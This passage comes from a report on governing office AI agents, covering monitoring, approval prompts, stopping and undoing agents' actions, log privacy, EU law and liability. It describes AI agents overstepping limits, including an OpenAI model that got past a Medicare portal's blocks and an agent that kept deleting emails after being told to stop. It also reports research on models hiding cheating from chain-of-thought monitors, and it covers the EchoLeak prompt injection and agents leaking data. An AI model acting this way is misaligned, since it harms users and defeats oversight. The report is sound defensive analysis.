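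Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes defending against the effects of an injection instead of trying to detect it. Ordinary access checks evaluate each request separately, so they can miss a sequence of permitted actions that together amount to a leak. Tallam's design tracks what has happened in the session, so an agent that has read confidential data may no longer be allowed to send anything outside the company, even a message it could have sent before reading the data.

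The same condition works as a monitoring rule, and an attacker can't get around it by rewording the text. It would catch an agent that read the price agreements and then emailed a stranger. It would also raise an alert whenever the agent correctly emailed a customer their own quote, so a sales team would see a lot of false alarms. It would miss a leak into the company's own Slack. Tallam has tested the core of the policy engine but leaves testing the full system with live agents to later work.

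Drift detection also depends on what an agent does, whatever the cause. An injection that sends the sales agent to the pay table would raise the same flag as a mistake by the agent, which is enough to get a person to look. An injection that only leads the agent to a different customer's record won't raise the flag.

### How four failures came to light

Outside researchers found EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions, which Copilot might read when that person later asked an unrelated question. Copilot could then pass on internal data without the person clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers and said it had not affected any customers. The researchers found the weakness by looking for it and testing it themselves, so this case shows the value of testing rather than monitoring.

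In early 2026, Microsoft told administrators in a service notice that Copilot Chat had been summarising emails labelled confidential. A fault in Microsoft's code had let it use messages in Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where a company had set a policy to keep labelled emails out of Copilot. This kind of failure is hard to detect from logs, because the broken control didn't refuse the request and so there was no refusal to record. A company could have found the fault by putting a labelled dummy email in each folder and asking Copilot to summarise it, then repeating the test every week, since the control may have worked when the company first checked.

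In the third case, Shane Mac, a startup chief executive, gave an agent from Musk's company SpaceXAI, which he had named "Personal CFO", read-only access to his bank accounts. A second agent, "Chief of Staff", had access to his company's Slack. Around the start of October 2026, his monthly financial report appeared under his name in a channel for the company's executives, as Tangermann reports in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (2026). The report included his balances and his spending on a home gym. Mac found out when an employee sent him a screenshot, according to Mint. Heute's *KI postet Finanzen von CEO in Firmen-Slack* reports that other executives could see the figures for about two hours.

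Mac had kept the finance agent out of Slack, but the two agents could exchange messages. Each used only access he had given it. The company's monitoring would have had little evidence of a problem, since Slack's log would show a message from Mac's account in a channel he belonged to. The bank access came from his personal setup, which the company had no reason to log. A second model that read outgoing messages might have recognised a bank statement, even without information about the task.

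The fourth case involved an experimental internal model at OpenAI, not an office agent. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had asked the model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figures, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The portal holds aggregate data, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

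The breach should have been among the easier kinds to detect. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal's blocks had told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them, as Jose and Thomas report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (2026). Yet government systems failed to detect it, and OpenAI found it only in a later review. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament:

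| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security reports | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email in its daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

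OpenAI was reviewing earlier training and evaluation work because of a separate incident at Hugging Face, an AI research platform. The review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", far more than people could read. Other companies can do the same on a smaller scale by turning what they learn from each incident into a rule and running it over their old logs, if they have kept them.

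Of the 83 days before OpenAI told the agency, 29 came after its security team had recorded the breach, so better detection would not have shortened that part of the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have handled its response better. In its September email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but by the end of the month it said the model had, according to Anews. The first report of an incident is often incomplete, and the agency needed its own logs to check OpenAI's account.

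### Why the agent did it

A log can show that the sales agent opened the price agreements, but not why. The same entry would appear whether the agent needed a figure for the summary, confused two files with similar names, or followed an instruction in a customer's email. These causes call for different responses: a clearer request for the first, better file names for the second, and a security investigation for the third.

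Asking an agent why it made a mistake may not reveal the cause. When Mac asked his agent, it answered, "Wrong audience for personal cash—period," which only restates what went wrong. A language model answers such a question by writing new text based on whatever is still in its context. It has no reliable way to look up what produced its earlier choice, and it may give a tidy reason that played no part.

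The published accounts of Mac's case don't agree on the cause either. According to Mint, the agent had confused chat groups with similar names, and Mac wrote that it had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly". According to Heute, the second agent treated the executive channel as the right place because the first had the title of CFO, and Mac said that nobody had asked for the post. The accounts suggest different remedies, such as clearer channel names, different titles for agents or no contact between them. Mac temporarily disconnected all his personal connectors, a precaution that applies whichever account is correct.

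A model's chain of thought, the text it writes while it works, is better evidence because it comes before the action. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), using a coding agent that sometimes cheated on its tests. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs caught 60% of the main kinds of cheating. A monitor that could read the reasoning caught 95%, because the model often wrote down that it planned to cheat.

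However, models don't always write down what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that doesn't mention a prompt injection is therefore poor evidence that the injection had no influence.

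Baker and colleagues also found that when they trained a model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it could learn to keep cheating without mentioning it in its reasoning. This gives vendors a reason not to train a model's reasoning to look good, but customers can't easily check whether a vendor has done so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns more generally that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last.

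Many customers can't use the model's reasoning as evidence. Anthropic's transcripts for Cowork, for example, leave it out. A company that has the reasoning can treat it as a lead and check it against other records. If the agent wrote that the customer's file contained a note with instructions to fetch the price list, an investigator can open the file and look for the note.

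## Approving, stopping and undoing an agent's actions

Monitoring often detects a harmful action only after the agent has completed it. To prevent harmful actions, a company can make the agent pause and ask a person for approval. If a harmful action goes ahead anyway, somebody has to shut the agent down and repair the damage.

### When the agent has to ask

By default, OpenAI's workspace agents are set to "Always ask" before write actions, according to OpenAI's help page (copy of 22 November 2026). For some apps, the agent's builder can change this to "Never ask" or choose which actions need approval. For example, the builder could let the agent save email drafts freely but require approval to send them. The setting doesn't cover reading, so the agent can open a price agreement without asking anyone.

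A sales manager who builds an agent and gets tired of the prompts can therefore turn them off for everybody who uses it.

Approval is harder to arrange when a task starts with nobody present. OpenAI's guide *Trigger a Workspace Agent from the API* (18 June 2026) warns that a run started by another program may produce no output if a write still needs approval. A quarterly summary started at 6 a.m. could still be waiting for approval at noon. This gives builders a reason to choose "Never ask" for unattended tasks. OpenAI advises them to approve only low-risk writes automatically, and to keep the prompts for sensitive ones until the business owner has reviewed the workflow.

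Glean, which makes workplace search and agent software, lets only a small set of write actions run in the background, and these run without prompting the user, according to its undated page *Human in the loop experience for actions*. Companies can turn on an inbox that notifies users when a background task is waiting for approval. With either product, the sales team could have the scheduled task save its summary as a draft for a person to check and post.

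In Claude Tag, a user's approval of a single sensitive action was still only a plan when Anthropic described the agent's access model.

### Whether people read what they approve

Jim Sherlock, an executive at the security firm ProCircular, doubts that approval prompts add much oversight. In *Why enterprises need governance frameworks for agentic AI*, he argues that people delegate work because they are already overloaded, so they will click through an agent's prompts as they do cookie banners. He offers no data, but measurements from 2026 largely support his argument.

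Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, though they may do so because they prefer another approach and not because the plan is dangerous.

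Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. They weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative.

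Some approval prompts give even a careful person little information for deciding whether to allow an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 31 of these, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better approval prompts help. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A prompt injection leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless if the approval prompt shows only this last step.

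The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each volunteer judged six harmful requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
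| The details, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising it around the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

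Half the requests in this experiment were harmful, and the volunteers' only task was to judge them. A busy manager who rarely sees harmful requests will probably miss a larger share of them, even with the best of these screens.

### Alternatives to asking every time

Letting people set rules in advance is one way to reduce prompts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another had a model review them. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

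The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group using them blocked a smaller share of the unwanted activity. Its rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of people who approved each action and 14.5 points below that of the automated review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, they approved 133. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show exactly why the rules did worse.

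A company can instead require approval only for actions that would be hard to undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always blocks some actions, automatically allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person, based on whether the action can be reversed and how much damage it could do. At 33 seconds each, 200 approvals would take a manager nearly two hours, while ten would take less than six minutes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that the approval prompt should show whether the action is recoverable. These proposals are sensible, but whether managers would use the time they save to read more carefully is still untested.

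The evidence for automated screening is stronger, at least for coding. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and did equally well in long and short sessions. It blocked 800 dangerous commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that it allowed. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to use, so some of this difference may come from the kind of work they did.

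Yan's results are less favourable to screening, as they imply that people who approved each action blocked five or six percentage points more of the unwanted activity than the automated reviewer did. The gap is small for a study of this size, but it suggests that screening loses much of its advantage when an action is outside the task but not obviously dangerous, which is common in office work.

After a refusal, an agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Anthropic presents this as an advantage because Claude usually finds a safer route. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* described an agent that continued with another approach after several refusals. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

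In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. For high-stakes changes to live systems, it still recommends that people review Claude's actions. A sales team could similarly screen every action automatically and ask a person to review only customer emails, deletions and data leaving the company.

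### A shared agent in more than 20 teams

These experiments last minutes or hours and mostly involve one person supervising one agent. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, September 2026) studied a shared agent in ordinary work at a large technology company. More than 20 teams used the agent over five months, and it produced over 11,000 responses. The authors work at Google, and some of them built the agent, but a separate group of researchers ran and analysed the interviews.

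Team Agent had its own service account. It could answer questions, file bugs, schedule meetings and edit documents, and often did so without anyone asking. In June and July, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 teams, 11 of them software engineers. They chose people with both positive and negative views, so the interviews show a range of problems but not how common each was. Eight of the 17 had used the agent for a month or less.

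One participant called the agent a "lifesaver", and another said it had found a design document that a colleague had overlooked for a month. But several thought it had too much freedom from the start. They compared it with a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and more independence after doing them well. One team gave the agent only low-stakes work in its own chat, where colleagues could correct mistakes. Another participant learned early on not to trust the agent and began ignoring it.

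It was unclear who directed the agent and who was responsible for the work it handled or created. One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. The agent also created work for people who hadn't asked for any, and tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs. When it replied to a request for help in the group chat, colleagues sometimes assumed that someone was dealing with the problem, even if the reply was useless.

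The people who corrected the agent were often those whose work it had disrupted. In one case, it treated differences between versions of a document as errors and left a series of comments. The developers received notifications the next morning and had to stop work to check them. When the agent made a chain of edits in a shared document, the software had no easy way to isolate and reverse them.

Correcting the agent's future behaviour was also difficult. One participant told it to respond less often, and it agreed, but she couldn't see what had changed in its memory. The researchers recommend separate permissions for agents, clear responsibility for what they do, and more autonomy only as they prove reliable. The study relied on reports from people at one technology company and did not test whether these measures work. It suggests that somebody on each team needs the time and authority to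 correct the agent, because otherwise the job falls to whoever notices the mistake.

### What an agent can do before anyone reacts

Suppose a sales agent starts writing wrong phone numbers into the CRM without asking for approval. It makes 10 changes a minute, and its log entries take 30 minutes to arrive, the limit within which OpenAI aims to deliver 99% of them:

10 actions per minute × 30 minutes = 300 actions

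Suppose an agent makes ten changes a minute and the company receives the first record of them after 30 minutes. The agent has made 300 changes by then. If a reviewer takes another 15 minutes to notice a problem and five more to stop the agent, the total rises to 500. If the agent's whole task takes 20 minutes, it will finish before the company receives any record of it.

A faster log would help, but a person would still need time to understand the problem. Limiting the number of changes in each run is more dependable. If the agent had to stop after 20 changes and wait for someone to check them, it could make at most 20 wrong changes before that check, however late the log was.

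### An emergency stop

Once someone notices the problem, the company has to stop the current run and close every route by which the agent could continue:

1. Halt the run. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents* reported that companies can pause OpenAI's agents if something goes wrong. Telling an agent to stop in the chat is less reliable. Yan describes a case in which a safety researcher's agent began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Administrators should also find the control in advance for runs that other software starts. OpenAI's *Trigger workspace agent runs* lists a request that starts a run and another that checks its status, but none that stops it.
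2. Disable the agent. In Entra, this prevents its identity from getting new tokens but keeps the identity and its details for investigators, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities*. If nobody knows which agent is responsible, an administrator can use Conditional Access to block broad categories of agents.
3. Revoke its credentials. An administrator has to withdraw any separate keys in the CRM and the file store, and end open sessions there.
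4. Cancel its schedules and triggers. Another program may still be sending the agent work. OpenAI puts these requests in a queue, so somebody should check for runs that haven't started. A run can also be suspended while it waits for an outside action, and a colleague who doesn't know about the incident might let it continue.
5. Check its sub-agents. A sub-agent may have its own identity, tokens and schedule, possibly on another vendor's platform. Disabling the sales agent doesn't necessarily stop an analysis agent that it started ten minutes earlier.

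Sponsors can disable an agent in Entra, but they may not be able to turn it back on. According to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, a September update specifies that only an owner or administrator can re-enable a disabled agent. This appears to settle the earlier contradiction in Microsoft's pages, and means a sponsor can't restart an agent while the security team is still investigating.

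### Why a token can outlast the agent's account

Disabling the agent does not automatically cancel a token it already has. The CRM can verify the token's signature and expiry time without checking in Entra whether the account is still active. At 10 changes a minute, the agent could make 100 more changes after an administrator disables it if its token lasts ten minutes, or 4,800 if it lasts eight hours.

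Microsoft's continuous access evaluation (CAE) lets a system refuse a token after access has been withdrawn, even if the token still has a valid signature and hasn't expired (Insinuator, *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID*, 2026). CAE is based on CAEP, a protocol for notifying other systems when access is withdrawn.

CAE works only where the company has set it up and the connected system supports it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) says that some Microsoft 365 services use it. Collab365, a site for Microsoft 365 users, adds that the application must request tokens designed for CAE and that the company needs the right policy and licence. It also warns that an old token can keep working for a time after an application's secret is changed. A CRM from another vendor may not support CAE, so the administrator should also block the agent's account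 there.

A company can measure how quickly a disabled agent stops by giving a test agent a harmless repeating task, such as adding a line to a file every ten seconds. An administrator then disables the agent and times how long new lines keep appearing.

Revoking a shared identity can also interrupt work unrelated to the incident. If a problem in a public sales channel leads the company to revoke Claude Tag's shared identity, the support team's agent may lose access to customer tickets and finance may not get its scheduled report. According to Anthropic, administrators can also disable Claude Tag in specific channels, which is better if they know where the problem started. If they don't, revoking the shared identity is safer while they find out. Direct messages run on users' own accounts, so revoking the shared identity won't stop work there.

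### Which actions the company can undo

After the agent stops, the company has to decide what to do about each action the agent took. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those that someone can reverse exactly, and those that need a further step to make up for them. It puts emails in the third group because the sender can follow up with a correction. Some actions have no remedy, or one that costs too much. Tallam emphasises that an email "cannot be unsent" and wants company policy to authorise irreversible actions explicitly before an agent can take them.

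For a sales agent, the main cases look like this:

| What the agent did | What repairs it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a file | Restore the earlier version | Colleagues may have acted on the wrong version |
| Deleted a customer record | Recover it from the CRM's recycle bin or a backup | Recent changes may be missing, or no copy may exist |
| Sent an email | Send a correction | The customer may already have relied on it |
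| Disclosed confidential data | Remove the post, restrict access and warn those affected | People still know what they read, and may have copies |
| Saved a false note in memory | Delete the note and any copies | Earlier answers and actions may have relied on it |

Disclosure is easy to misclassify as reversible, because the agent may not have changed any record and deleting a Slack post takes only seconds. But people who have already read a customer's discount in the post will still know it. The company can replace a disclosed password, but it can't do the same with a customer's confidential price. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes standard labels for how reversible an agent's tools are, therefore treats disclosure explicitly.

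Undoing even reversible changes takes care when there are hundreds of them. Suppose the agent entered 300 wrong phone numbers and salespeople have already corrected 12 by hand. Restoring the whole CRM to its earlier state would erase those corrections, along with everyone else's work since then. A better method is to compare each current number with the one the agent wrote and restore the old number only where they match. If several agents changed the same records, the company has to reverse their actions in a compatible order.

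Developers can prepare to undo some of an agent's actions by using the saga pattern. They divide a long task into steps and write a repair for each, such as cancelling an order that the agent has just created. Few systems for agents with long-term memory seem to have anything similar. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, found that 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back changes.

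### Correcting what would cause it again

Restoring the phone numbers doesn't stop the agent from changing them again next Monday. The company also has to correct whatever led to the mistake, which might be in several places:

- The agent's instructions. If they tell it to trust an old contact list, an editor has to change them and publish the new version.
- Its permissions. If the task needs only the customers' names, an administrator can remove the agent's right to edit phone numbers.
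- Its memory. A note such as "the spreadsheet has the newest numbers" can affect tasks long after the conversation that produced it.
- The material it reads. If a prompt injection in a customer record caused the change, the agent may follow it again until somebody removes the text.

In OpenAI's workspace agents, a builder can look through earlier versions of an agent and republish one that worked. That can restore the agent's previous instructions, but it doesn't restore CRM records that the newer version changed or recall emails it sent. Restoring the customer records also leaves the faulty instructions in place.

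An agent's memory may need correcting in more than one place. As of 29 April 2026, OpenAI kept an agent's memory separately for each user in ChatGPT and for each channel in Slack. If the agent saved the same false note in a sales channel's memory and a manager's ChatGPT memory, deleting it from the channel would leave the manager's copy. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the stored information that led to it. The company could then use the false note to find each phone number that the agent changed because of it.

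Even if the agent says it will behave differently, somebody should test it by repeating the original task with the same kind of input, preferably on dummy customer records, and checking the result in the CRM. The agent can then return to real work, with read-only access at first. When it regains permission to change records, the company can require approval for each change until a reasonable number have gone through without errors.

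## Who may read the logs and which records the law requires

An investigator who reconstructs an agent's mistake also learns a lot about the people who used it. If a salesperson asks the agent to soften a complaint about their manager, and later to explain a pricing rule they should have learned months ago, the transcript includes both requests. It can also include messages the agent found while searching Slack, some of them from colleagues who have never used the agent.

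Turning off content capture removes the text, but email addresses, folder paths and approval decisions stay in Cowork's telemetry. A month of these entries shows when someone starts work, which projects they have open and how often they approved something that went wrong. Anthropic says every session in its Compliance API is "attributable to an individual user" and presents this as an advantage. This attribution helps investigators, but it also lets an employer compile a history of one person's questions and errors.

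### Three ways to keep the record

Suppose a customer's discount appears in the wrong channel and the company wants to know how it got there. What it can find out, and how much of its employees' work it exposes, depends on how it keeps its records:

| | Metadata only | Transcripts open to security staff | Transcripts sealed until an investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the investigator learns | Which sessions were active and whether tool calls succeeded | What the requester asked and what the agent read and posted | The same, after somebody approves access |
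| Cost to the investigator | May never find the cause | Has to read through a lot of unrelated private material | Has to wait, and can't browse for problems nobody has reported |
| Cost to the employee | Working hours, folder names and approvals stay visible | Security staff can read any question at any time | The text still exists, but nobody reads it without a reason |

Most offices would probably do best to use metadata for daily monitoring and keep transcripts sealed unless an investigation needs them. A request to open a transcript should specify the incident, the people and the dates, so that a search for one discount, for example, doesn't become a review of someone's transcripts for the whole year.

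Sealing the transcripts doesn't reduce how much the company collects. A thief who copies the store gets everything in it, and a court may order the company to hand it over, so the company also needs a date for deleting old transcripts. If employees expect their manager to read every prompt, some may use a personal agent on their own phone, where the company has no record.

### When the administrator is in the log

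The administrator who set up the sales agent probably uses it too, and may have caused the leak by giving it too much access to the CRM. If the same person controls the records, they could read a complaint about themselves or turn off the export. They could also delete the Slack channel, which deletes Claude Tag's transcripts without leaving an entry in the audit log.

A company can reduce this risk by dividing the work:

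- Agent administrators set permissions and see usage figures, but cannot open transcripts.
- An investigator can open them for a specific incident, after someone outside the IT department agrees.
- The logs go to a store where agent administrators cannot change or delete anything.
- Internal auditors check who has opened which transcripts.

In a small company with one administrator, a director or an outside lawyer could hold the only key to the transcripts. Administrators can often give themselves new rights, so any such change should alert someone else. A data protection officer can advise on requests to open transcripts but shouldn't run the monitoring, because European data protection law bars them from tasks that create a conflict of interest.

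### Data protection law and works councils

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers prompts, folder paths and approval decisions when a company can link them to a person. The company needs a legal ground for recording them. Consent is rarely valid because an employee can't easily refuse their employer, so companies usually rely on a legitimate interest such as security, which they must weigh against the employee's privacy.

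The company must tell staff what it records, why, and how long it keeps the records. It may collect only the data it needs for that purpose, and must delete the data once the need ends. Keeping a log for security doesn't entitle a manager to use it in appraisals. Employees can generally ask for a copy of their own data, which may include their prompts. If the monitoring is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, as systematic monitoring of staff often is, the company must assess the impact before starting.

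In *Bărbulescu v Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had failed to protect a sales engineer's privacy. His employer had asked him to open a chat account for customers' enquiries. It recorded his messages for about a week, including private ones to his family, and dismissed him for personal use of the account. Among other things, the Romanian courts hadn't established whether the company had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go and that it might read his messages. A company that bans private use of its sales agent should therefore still tell staff who can read the transcripts.

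National law can give staff a say in workplace monitoring as well as a right to be told about it. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, the elected body that represents staff, before introducing technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the employer and works council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

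In January 2024, the labour court in Hamburg refused a works council's request to stop staff from using ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a browser, and the employer could not see what those accounts recorded. A product such as Cowork, by contrast, can send the employer telemetry about each user, so a German company should expect to negotiate with its works council before turning telemetry on. The agreement is a good place to settle who may open transcripts.

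### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own rules on logs, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. It calls the vendor the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer", so in this law the deployer is the employer. The provider has to build a high-risk system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the employer's duties, including these:

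- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. This covers only logs under the employer's control. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.
- Inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using the system in the workplace.
- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
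- Tell people if the system makes decisions about them or helps to make them.
- Suspend the system and notify the provider and the authorities if there is reason to think that using it as instructed poses a risk under the Act.

None of these duties applies yet. For uses such as managing staff, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and national supervision as reasons. Employers' duties under the GDPR and the German works council rule still apply.

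Some systems may remain outside the rules after December 2027. If a vendor puts a system on the market before the new date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly afterwards. Office agents change almost every month, so vendors and regulators may disagree about which updates are significant. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

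### When an office agent becomes high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes making decisions on promotion, dismissal and the terms of employment, allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating staff. An agent that summarises sales isn't high-risk just because it works in an office. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which uses count as high-risk. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May, so the final version may differ.

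The table applies the draft, and the worked cases in the European Commission's *Employment*, to a sales team:

| What the agent does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises northern sales | Not high-risk | It doesn't evaluate staff or make decisions about them |
| Gives each enquiry to the nearest salesperson | Not high-risk | Location is an objective criterion |
| Gives the best enquiries to those who reply fastest | High-risk | It allocates work by behaviour |
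| Ranks salespeople for their manager | High-risk | It evaluates performance |
| Warns only the salesperson that a quote has the wrong recipient | Not high-risk | It supports the worker and reports to nobody else |
| Compiles attendance records that staff entered themselves | Exempt | It doesn't score or flag anyone |

A system stays on the high-risk list even if a manager makes the final decision or several agents split the work. If one agent collects response times, another turns them into scores and a third drafts the appraisals, the three count as a single system under the draft guidelines.

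The classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system. A vendor may sell an agent for general office work, and a sales manager may then schedule it to rank the team every Friday. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than the employer's. A single request for a ranking is less likely to count as high-risk than a weekly one, because the draft is about systematic monitoring.

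The same question arises for a language model that reads agents' transcripts to find leaks. The European Commission's draft excludes systems that companies use only to protect property and company assets, or to meet outside legal obligations such as logging financial transactions. If the personnel department starts using the model to find out which employees approve actions carelessly, the exclusion no longer applies. Employers therefore have a legal reason as well as a privacy reason to keep security logs out of appraisals.

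### A longer retention rule for brokers

Some industries have to keep communications for much longer than six months. Under Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, brokers must keep copies of the communications they send and receive about their business, including internal memoranda, for at least three years, and in an easily accessible place for the first two.

A brokerage should assume that the record-keeping rule covers an email its agent sends to a client or an analysis the agent posts in Slack. It is less clear whether the rule also covers the searches the agent runs while preparing them. The brokerage can't rely on Claude Tag's transcripts to meet the rule, because they disappear if somebody deletes the channel. If the GDPR also applies, the brokerage can keep the email to the client for the required three years but may have to delete the rest of the session sooner.

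### Who answers for what the agent does

Suppose the sales agent emails a customer a 30% discount that nobody approved, and the customer places an order. The agent isn't a legal person, so the customer can't sue it. In practice, the customer will make any claim against the company.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot. The tribunal called it "remarkable" that the airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim, which limits its weight as a precedent. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, involved much larger sums and concerned trades that computer programs had made at wildly wrong prices. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says the company that deployed the program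 was bound by its trades, whether or not anyone had foreseen them.

The vendor may share the responsibility. In *Mobley v Workday*, a US court in July 2024 let a claim proceed on the theory that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using it. The court had not yet decided whether Workday was liable.

Naming a sponsor for the agent in the registry doesn't change the company's position towards the customer. Colleagues can use the entry to find out who should explain what the agent is for and who can switch it off, but it doesn't show that the sponsor authorised the discount, could have prevented it or has to pay for it. For a high-risk system, naming a sponsor may not satisfy the AI Act's oversight rule, because a manager who inherited thirty agents and can't read their logs hardly has the competence and authority the rule requires.

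Lawyers can make a good case that existing rules are enough. A company chooses to use an agent, benefits from it and can restrict it, so the law can treat the agent's acts as the company's own. The agent's unpredictability is a poor excuse, as Blycha and colleagues themselves argue that, after so many published incidents, a company should expect an agent to exceed its instructions occasionally. On this view, the customer mostly needs the law to provide access to evidence, which the logs can supply.

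Blycha and colleagues nevertheless see a "legal attribution gap". A credential shows that an agent had technical access, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly authorised it to offer a discount. With a human salesperson, the customer can often rely on apparent authority. If the company's conduct suggests that the salesperson may set prices, the company can be bound even if it privately forbade discounts. The law is less settled for software, especially when the customer's own agent accepted the offer. *Quoine* doesn't fully answer the question, because the court looked at what the programmer knew, and nobody programmed each step that a language model takes.

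Some companies are already acting on this uncertainty. Blycha and colleagues report that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts, and quote a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley who said there were no agreed standards for who is liable. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors, in its November 2026 filing for a stock market listing, that it is unclear when an agent's actions bind the company using it. Lawyers list as many risks as they can in such filings, so the warning is evidence of uncertainty but doesn't indicate how a court would rule. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks involving its agents. The case may clarify what safeguards vendors owe the public.

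As a remedy, Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry of agents, with legal limits that software checks before each action. They designed the system themselves, and their experiment on whether it reduces harm is still running. The system seems more than a company needs when its agent misinforms one of its customers, since it is usually clear under existing law which company is responsible. Their claim of a legal gap is more convincing when two companies' agents deal with each other, or when a vendor and its customer dispute who should bear the loss.

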